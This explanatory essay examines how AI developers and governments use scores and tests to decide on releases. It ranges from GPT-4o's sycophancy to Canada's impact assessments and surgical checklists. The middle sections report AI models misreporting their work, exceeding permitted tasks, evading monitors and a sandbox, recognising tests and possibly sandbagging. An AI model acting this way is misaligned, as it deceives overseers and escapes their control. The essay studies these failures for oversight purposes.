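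The main fault was that the A/B test measured the wrong thing. It may have accurately measured how much people liked the new version, but people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The same kind of rating then counted in the model's favour in the A/B test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the training had gone too far.

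OpenAI overruled its testers because the scores were good. The software developer Willison (2025) called this decision the biggest miss in the affair. His criticism is reasonable because the testers gave the only warning that OpenAI describes from its review.

Even so, the testers' warning was vague and included no probability of harm. OpenAI also hasn't published how often they felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. They would flag 4 of the 5 faulty updates and 19 of the 95 good ones, so only 4 of the 23 flagged updates, or about 17%, would be faulty.

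A 17% chance of a serious fault is more than three times the usual rate, which is a good reason to delay an update for a few days but a weak reason to cancel it. Testers' unease is most useful when it leads to a better test, so OpenAI could have asked them to describe what bothered them and then written prompts to check for it.

OpenAI changed its process in several ways:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, considering both scores and staff impressions.
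- Problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if nobody could measure them well and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its approval process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

These are sensible changes, but OpenAI didn't publish a rule for how much concern among testers should stop a launch. Without one, staff under pressure to ship could again launch a model despite a few testers' concerns.

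### xAI's two limits

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, went further than most developers by publishing numbers that a model had to meet before release. The first version was unfinished. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, had a table of benchmarks with "X%" in place of a limit. For the Virology Capabilities Test it suggested 15% as an example, below the expert virologists' average.

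In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two limits:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had developed with SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

xAI kept the virology test on its list of benchmarks but set no limit for it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both numbers in December and repeated a plan to add more.

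xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer sets numerical limits. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, apply a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This lets xAI consider evidence that two benchmarks would miss, but outsiders can no longer check whether a model met the standard.

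The old limits were also looser than they may sound. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass, but if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 56% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.96^20). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse a similar one, but the answer rate is still a poor guide to what a patient attacker can obtain.

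The honesty limit allowed a model to lie in 49% of the cases in the MASK test. xAI intended the limit as a safeguard against losing control of a model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is a little too strong, since a model that lies readily under pressure might also lie about sabotaging its developers' work. But a model could pass MASK easily and still resist being shut down.

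By April 2026 xAI had also modified the test, MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A limit of one in two may be stricter or looser on the modified version than on the original, so readers can't assume that the two results mean the same thing.

### What Grok did in public

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. Around the start of 2026, people on X used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images.

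Neither limit covered harms like these. A model could refuse every restricted chemistry question and never lie under pressure, yet still produce hateful posts or sexual images of a real person. Even if xAI's scores were accurate, they did not measure the risk of these harms.

xAI wrote the limits to address malicious use and loss of control, so the July posts do not show that the limits failed at their intended job. Its August framework, which came after the posts, focused on attacks that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The posts do show that the limits would not have prevented such an incident, though xAI may not have relied on them for that.

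xAI's wider claim is harder to defend. Six weeks after the antisemitic posts, the August framework concluded that xAI's models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world use. The propensities it discussed were mainly deception and sycophancy, so the sentence may have been true as xAI meant it. A reader who wanted to know whether Grok behaved acceptably in public would have come away with the wrong idea.

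In its framework, xAI also presented Grok's public replies on X as a safeguard, because both xAI and the public could see problems and respond quickly. Public scrutiny can shorten an incident, but it begins only after someone has seen the hateful post or the image.

The four main risk categories in xAI's June 2026 framework are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and a new one, harmful manipulation. The framework now also mentions harm to fundamental rights and lists incident databases and user feedback among the evidence that xAI may use. Sexual images made without consent don't clearly belong in any of the four categories, although xAI says it may also assess other risks.

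### Why an accurate benchmark can still mislead

A benchmark is valid for a decision if its results provide the information people need to make that decision. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor et al., 2025) examines 26 popular language model benchmarks and identifies 57 ways a benchmark could lead its users to a wrong or unsupported conclusion. It also lists 196 precautions that would make these failures less likely or less serious.

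The BenchRisk scoring system rates each benchmark on five qualities: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Higher scores mean users are less likely to draw a wrong conclusion about a model. All 26 benchmarks scored carried significant risk on at least one of the five qualities.

Tests that lack correctness or consistency produce wrong scores. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o lacked comprehensiveness, because they covered many qualities but left out the one that mattered. Intelligibility matters for a limit like xAI's, because a board member who reads that a model passed an honesty test may not realise that it could have lied nearly half the time. Longevity matters because models can outgrow a benchmark, as they did with Anthropic's research tests.

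BenchRisk calculates its scores with a formula, but the formula relies on people's judgments of how serious each failure would be and how much each precaution helps. It rates benchmarks, not the decisions that companies base on them. A carefully built test of whether a model refuses chemistry questions could deserve a high rating and still be useless for predicting whether the model will produce sexualised images.

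A developer can use past failures to check whether a test would catch a known problem. OpenAI has both the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and the version before it, so it can run any proposed sycophancy test on both. If the two versions get similar scores, the test would probably have missed the sycophancy in April 2025 and needs more work. xAI could do the same with the version of Grok that posted the antisemitic messages, as long as it also restores the instructions the model had at the time.

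This check is only a minimum requirement, because a test designed around one failure may not detect the next. Passing it is still a much better reason to trust a limit than the fact that the limit is a round number, such as one in two.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the model because internal tests had found problems with safety and alignment (how well a model does what people intend). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first.

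The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't identify. The coverage gives no failure rates or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed OpenAI's standard narrowly or by a wide margin.

The model had improved in another respect, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. An assistant that keeps trying after its first attempt fails is useful, but it may also keep trying after it is denied permission.

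A single combined score could hide that trade-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model scores 70 for persistence and 95 for staying within its permissions, while the new one scores 90 and 80. The average rises from 82.5 to 85, even though the new model exceeds its permissions more often. A release decision therefore also needs a minimum standard for each serious risk.

Jain explained the decision publicly, but the press accounts attribute it only to OpenAI. They don't establish whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive had the final say, or whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI does seem to have acted on its test results, even though that meant cancelling a major product the day before its developer conference.

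This rules out the simplest kind of overruling, in which a company sees a bad result and releases the model anyway. It is less clear whether the scores were right. The results for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, show how much can depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise calls the model stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

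Mint reports, however, that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on. This result and the fall from 48% to zero could both be correct, because the tests used different tasks. But a committee that saw only the fall might have concluded that OpenAI had largely solved the problem.

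According to Mint, OpenAI said that the model in the cancelled release was not the one involved in an incident on 20 September. In that incident, an OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

### The model that OpenAI released instead

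OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

One of Jain's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 had not clearly solved this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

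OpenAI may have reduced the problem to a level it considered acceptable, the two models may have failed in different ways, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept the risk. Publishing GPT-6.1's results next to GPT-6.2's on the same tests would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

The GPT-6.2 results may also be harder to trust. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both could make a dangerous model score as safer than it is.

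Outside testers also reached different conclusions from OpenAI about biology. The model scored slightly worse than the previous one on OpenAI's own tests for its "High" threshold, but Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and held back. Another possible explanation is that Sequitur tested different skills. OpenAI treated the model as High for biology anyway, so the disagreement probably mattered little for the safeguards it chose.

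### Why public failures are a biased sample

The public mostly hears about one kind of release decision:

| | The system would cause serious trouble | The system would not |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases it | A public failure, such as the GPT-4o update | A correct approval, which gets little attention |
| The company holds it back | A correct refusal, which outsiders may never hear about | A needless delay, which is hard to recognise |

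GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because its cancellation became public, but nobody knows which column it belongs in.

This selection makes scores look worse than they are. Suppose a company always follows its tests, and 10 of its next 100 updates have a serious fault. The tests catch eight and miss two. The expert testers, working without scores, feel uneasy about only five of the ten, including one that the tests missed. The company releases the two faulty updates that the tests missed, and both cause a scandal.

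The tests caught more of the faulty updates than the experts did, even though in the public record the tests were wrong both times and the experts were right once. This can happen because when a company releases only systems that pass its tests, every system that fails in public will have passed them, however good the tests are.

The GPT-4o case therefore shows that experts can notice something the scores miss, but not that they usually do better. If a company instead ignored the tests and released everything its experts felt good about, its public failures would all be cases where the experts were wrong.

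A fair comparison needs a record of every release decision, including those that caused no problems. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it could publish the test results, what the testers wrote before launch and what, if anything, went wrong afterwards. Five updates would be too few to settle which method is better, but readers could at least see whether the testers felt uneasy about every update.

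## Rules that require a scored estimate before approval

Companies rarely publish a full record of their release decisions, but a government can require one. It can also require a scored assessment before anyone approves a system. Such a rule won't improve decisions, though, if people complete the assessment carelessly or ignore the result.

No known trial has tested compulsory scoring for AI releases. The nearest evidence, from Canadian government departments, judges and surgical teams, suggests that a rule can change what people write down but have little effect on what they do.

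### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal departments must score automated systems that make or support decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as who receives a benefit or may enter the country. The rule took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It doesn't cover a company's decision to release a chatbot to the public.

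Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for the score and must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before the system goes into use. Staff answer the assessment's questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after any significant change.

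The assessment is a questionnaire. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the current scoring for its 65 questions about risk:

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| The project | 10 | 22 |
| The system | 9 | 17 |
| The algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| The data | 16 | 55 |
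| Total | 65 | 169 |

The score as a percentage of 169 determines the system's level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias and letting people appeal. A system that earns at least 80% of these points gets 15% off its risk score. Otherwise, the score stays the same.

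The level doesn't decide whether a department may launch the system. It decides which safeguards the department needs and who has to approve the launch. These were some of the requirements in 2024, before the government amended the rule:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
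| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

This is a sensible use of a score because it directs scrutiny to the riskier systems and leaves the final decision to people. But the questions about data are, oddly, worth more points than the questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points, or 31% of the maximum, and would be only Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. A system with no impact points could in theory reach 69% and Level III.

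A system can have a low total score despite a grave risk in one area if it scores low in several others. Real systems won't be as lopsided as this example, since software that can seriously harm people usually also uses their personal data.

A different problem is that the discount can make a system's level depend on a single point for precautions. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 of the 77 points for precautions, but with 62, its score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and it drops to Level II. Under the 2024 requirements, it would then no longer need a person to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the launch.

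### One system's 27 points

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show the scoring in practice. The department had a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims that might need recalculating. It used a machine learning model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the claims with no predicted change and give priority to the rest. It earned these risk points:

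| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The programme attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits | 3 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system replaces a human decision | 3 |
| The effects are reversible (1) and brief (1) | 2 |
| There is little or no impact on rights, health, finances or the environment (1 each) | 4 |
| The system uses personal information (4) in decisions about the same people (2) | 6 |
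| The data comes from several sources | 4 |
| Security classification, control and collection of the data | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The department's precautions did not lower its score. The total put the system at Level II under the questionnaire then in use, which had a different scale from today's, so the department needed one outside review and a public notice, but no special approval.

Just over half of the points came from questions about data. The effect on people's finances added only one point, because the department answered that there would be "little to no impact". It estimated that people whose claims it wrongly closed would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900, and argued that few claims would change. That answer is defensible, but another official might have called $900 a moderate loss for someone who had been out of work. Officials still choose each answer by unaided judgement,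 although the rule fixes how many points it earns.

The department also wrote that the chance of a change was around 10% and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If the 10% figure refers to all the claims, a rule that labelled every claim "no change" would also have been right about 90% of the time. The accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model could tell changed claims from unchanged ones. None of the scored risk questions covered how often the model was wrong.

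### Compliance and consistency in Canada

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed "increase and verify departmental compliance" as a goal. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a report on compliance before launch.

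The Canadian government amended the rule in June 2025. *Progress on AI in government* reports that the changes strengthened senior officials' accountability and the requirements for testing and monitoring. The government evidently thought the earlier rule was too weak, but these documents don't include the number of systems that lacked an assessment.

Scores from different years also may not mean the same thing. A second employment insurance system got 30 points, three more than the first, but Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put it at Level I, which required neither an outside review nor a public notice. A change in the scale probably explains this, since World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that Canada has altered the questionnaire's scoring over time. To make the results comparable, the government would need to rescore some old systems under the new rule.

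A simpler test of consistency would be to have two teams score the same system without talking to each other, but nobody seems to have published the results of such a test.

The current rule could make risk scores too low. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for questions about precautions, because an unknown answer earns no credit. But for questions about risks, a team that never looked for a danger can get the same score as a team that looked and found nothing.

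The other feature is that only systems at Levels II to IV need outside review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A team that underestimates its system's risk may therefore avoid the expert who would have noticed the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems would help catch these mistakes and show how often departments score too low.

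None of this shows whether the assessments led to better decisions. The government could check whether systems at higher levels cause more problems, although it couldn't check the levels' calibration because they aren't probabilities. The 2024 review proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode a system. With those records, researchers could also check whether problems became rarer after departments adopted the safeguards that the score required.

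### What the EU asks of the largest developers

European rules cover the companies that Canada's leave out. If a general-purpose model is powerful enough to harm society at scale, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the company to test it for systemic risks, and to assess and reduce them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) that the law doesn't specify which tests would provide useful evidence.

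The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives more detail than the AI Act. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing and following it is one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. It can give numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or use words such as "moderate" or "critical". Allowing words is understandable, given how uncertain the numbers would be, but one word can cover a very wide range. In Anthropic's staff survey, people who meant 2% and people who meant 45% would have chosen the same answer.

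The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to set its own measurable levels of risk in advance, usually based on what a model can do, and explain why a model below a given level would be safe enough. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The company sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it.

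These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement is too new to show whether it makes estimates more accurate or stops any dangerous release.

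In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 86% agreed that assessing a model before release would effectively reduce that risk. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions are the most likely to fail, so the result is weak evidence about what a real law would achieve.

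### What developers have committed to

The largest developers have also written documents setting out their own rules for judging severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these documents for SaferAI, the organisation that estimated losses from cyberattacks. Each document was scored from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

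The median overall score was 18%. For risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it will know when it has reached that limit, the median was 17%. OpenAI did best with 28% and Cohere worst with 5%. A company that adopted the best practice the review found on each criterion would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any of the review's four areas.

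None of the 12 companies stated its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Such a statement might say that a company accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people:

1,000 deaths × 1/100,000 per year = 0.01 expected deaths per year

OpenAI defined severe harm but didn't say what probability of it they would accept. One member of a release committee could therefore approve a 1 in 100 chance of severe harm while another rejected a 1 in 10,000 chance, and both could say they were following the policy.

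If a limit applied only to expected deaths, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of a million deaths would count the same as a 1 in 100 annual chance of one death. Both come to 0.01 expected deaths per year, but many people would consider the first worse. A company could avoid this problem by setting a maximum probability for each level of severity.

Limits for safeguards were also mostly vague. Stelling and colleagues found no company that made a promise such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%. This seems slightly unfair to xAI, which at one point limited how many restricted questions a model could answer, though the reviewers may have counted that limit under a different heading.

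The percentages are rough. The reviewers graded what companies promised in these documents, so they couldn't tell whether a company did more in private or fell short of its promises. Many of the grades were matters of judgement. SaferAI and another scoring project, AI Lab Watch, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the reviewers graded.

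The finding about risk tolerance is more solid than the percentages, because anyone can check whether a document states a probability. Companies understandably avoid stating one. Under a Californian law, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a regulator can enforce a maximum probability more easily than a promise of "acceptable" risk. If lawmakers want numbers, they will probably have to require them from every company.

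### Kentucky's judges and the scores they could override

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score, but not to follow it, when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. Release without cash bail became the default for people with low or moderate scores, but a judge could depart from that default by giving a reason.

Stevenson (2018) studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people they released rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crime by people awaiting trial also increased.

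If the scores had made judges much better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, the judges could have released more people without an increase in missed hearings or crime, but that didn't happen. The law introduced the compulsory score and the new default together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. The study also had no randomised comparison, so other changes in the state could have influenced the results.

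The randomised trial in Wisconsin avoids the second problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that seeing a risk score didn't make judges' bail decisions significantly more accurate, and that the score on its own did worse than the judges. Formulas have a good record in other fields, but this exception is a reason to test a score before requiring it.

Overriding matters more when the score is good. Suppose that 10 of a company's updates have a serious fault, that a test would catch eight of them and that the reviewers would catch five unaided. If the reviewers follow the test in a random quarter of cases and otherwise trust their own judgement, they will catch 5.75 on average:

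(0.25 × 8) + (0.75 × 5) = 5.75

The company would have a much better test than its reviewers but get only a quarter of the benefit.

Executives may also override scores in a more dangerous direction than judges do. Judges have reason to be cautious, because releasing someone who then commits a crime may provoke public anger, while few people notice a needless detention. Executives have reason to release a risky system, because a delay hurts the company immediately and the harm from a release may never happen. A law could require executives to give a written reason for overriding a score, but Kentucky's experience suggests that this requirement deters people less as they get used to it.

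### Surgical checklists before and after they became routine

Surgery provides a larger test of whether a promising procedure still works when a whole health system adopts it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking whether the patient needs antibiotics. Like a required scored estimate, the checklist makes people stop and go through fixed questions before they proceed, though it doesn't produce a risk score.

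Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced it at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths and complications both fell sharply. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations:

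| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. If deaths there had fallen by the same proportion as in the first study, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%, or roughly 350 fewer deaths in the 106,000 operations after adoption. The actual drop was about 60 deaths, which could be due to chance. Ontario's result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with a near-halving of deaths.

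The first study probably overstated what an ordinary hospital could expect. It had no comparison group, and its hospitals had volunteered and received help from researchers. Several also had much more room for improvement than a typical Ontario hospital. But three months may have been too short for Ontario's surgical teams to learn to use the checklist well.

Box-ticking is another likely cause. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. Public reporting gave hospitals a reason to complete the form, whether or not anyone stopped to talk. A developer could likewise comply with a scoring rule by having a junior employee fill in the numbers after executives had chosen a release date.

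A checklist may also help less when teams complete only part of it. In *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied a Dutch hospital and found far fewer deaths among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist, but no clear benefit when teams had completed only part of it. Emergencies may explain some of this difference, because emergency patients are more likely to die and staff have less time to fill in the checklist.

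The comparison with surgery is probably too generous to scoring rules for AI. Some items on the surgical checklist protect patients directly, because a team that notices a missing antibiotic can give it at once. Calculating that a model has a 3% chance of causing an incident protects nobody unless someone acts on it. Canada's approach is better in this respect than requiring only a number, because each level comes with specific safeguards.

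### Scoring to pass

Once a score affects a launch, people have a reason to look for a better one. Without lying, a team could rerun a test with different settings, choose the more favourable of two reasonable answers, or add only the easiest precautions that improve the score.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but each run of a noisy test has a 20% chance of passing it. A team that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has about a 67% chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.8^5), even if it conducts every run honestly. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to register the test settings in advance and report every run, and by having outsiders repeat a random sample of the tests.

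A company has even more freedom in choosing how to combine results. Emmerson and colleagues built a public index that scores AI models from 0 to 100 (higher is safer) on the four risks in the EU's Code, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. When they replaced each item's average result with its worst, the 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Because some scores fell much further than others, this choice could also change which of two models looked safer.

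Users of the index can also decide how much to count a model's capability against it:

score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets an overall score of 80 when capability doesn't count (w = 0), about 57 when both count equally (w = 0.5) and 40 when only capability counts (w = 1), all from the same test results. Emmerson and colleagues let readers see and change the weight, but a company that publishes a single number could choose whichever weight it liked.

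The index gives Anthropic 73.5 and OpenAI 67.5. The decimal places make these figures look more precise than they are. When 21 volunteers tried the index, 20 felt they understood what a score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it didn't represent. The group was small and rated its own understanding, but the results suggest that readers may trust a score too much when they find it easy to read.

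The risk of false precision justifies reporting a range, but not leaving out numbers altogether. Someone who writes "between 0.1% and 5%" admits a lot of uncertainty but still makes a claim that others can challenge. If they write "moderate" instead, readers can't tell how uncertain they are.

### What a requirement can add

The most convincing benefit of requiring a score is that it leaves a record. Stevenson could study Kentucky's law because the state had kept data on defendants' risk scores, judges' decisions and what happened next. Without those data, people might still believe the law had worked as intended. No comparable record exists for AI releases, so even a requirement that did little to improve current decisions could help companies and regulators make better ones later.

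Companies would need to record the probability of a specific harm within a year, because a score such as 27 points can't be compared with how often harm occurs. They would also need to record why anyone overrode the score and what happened after the release. For rare disasters, it would take a long time to judge accuracy even with these records, although they would show whether companies had ignored their own warnings.

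A compulsory score can also make assessments more consistent, because every team has to consider the same questions. The gain is smaller if teams can interpret the questions differently, as Canadian officials can. A signature shows who accepted a risk. However, an official might use a low score as an excuse not to think further.

A government could test such a rule while introducing it. Canada, for example, could let departments keep their current process for existing systems and randomly choose which departments must be the first to add a probability estimate and an independent second score. Comparing complaints, successful appeals and harmful errors over the next two years would give it better evidence about compulsory scoring for AI than anyone has now.
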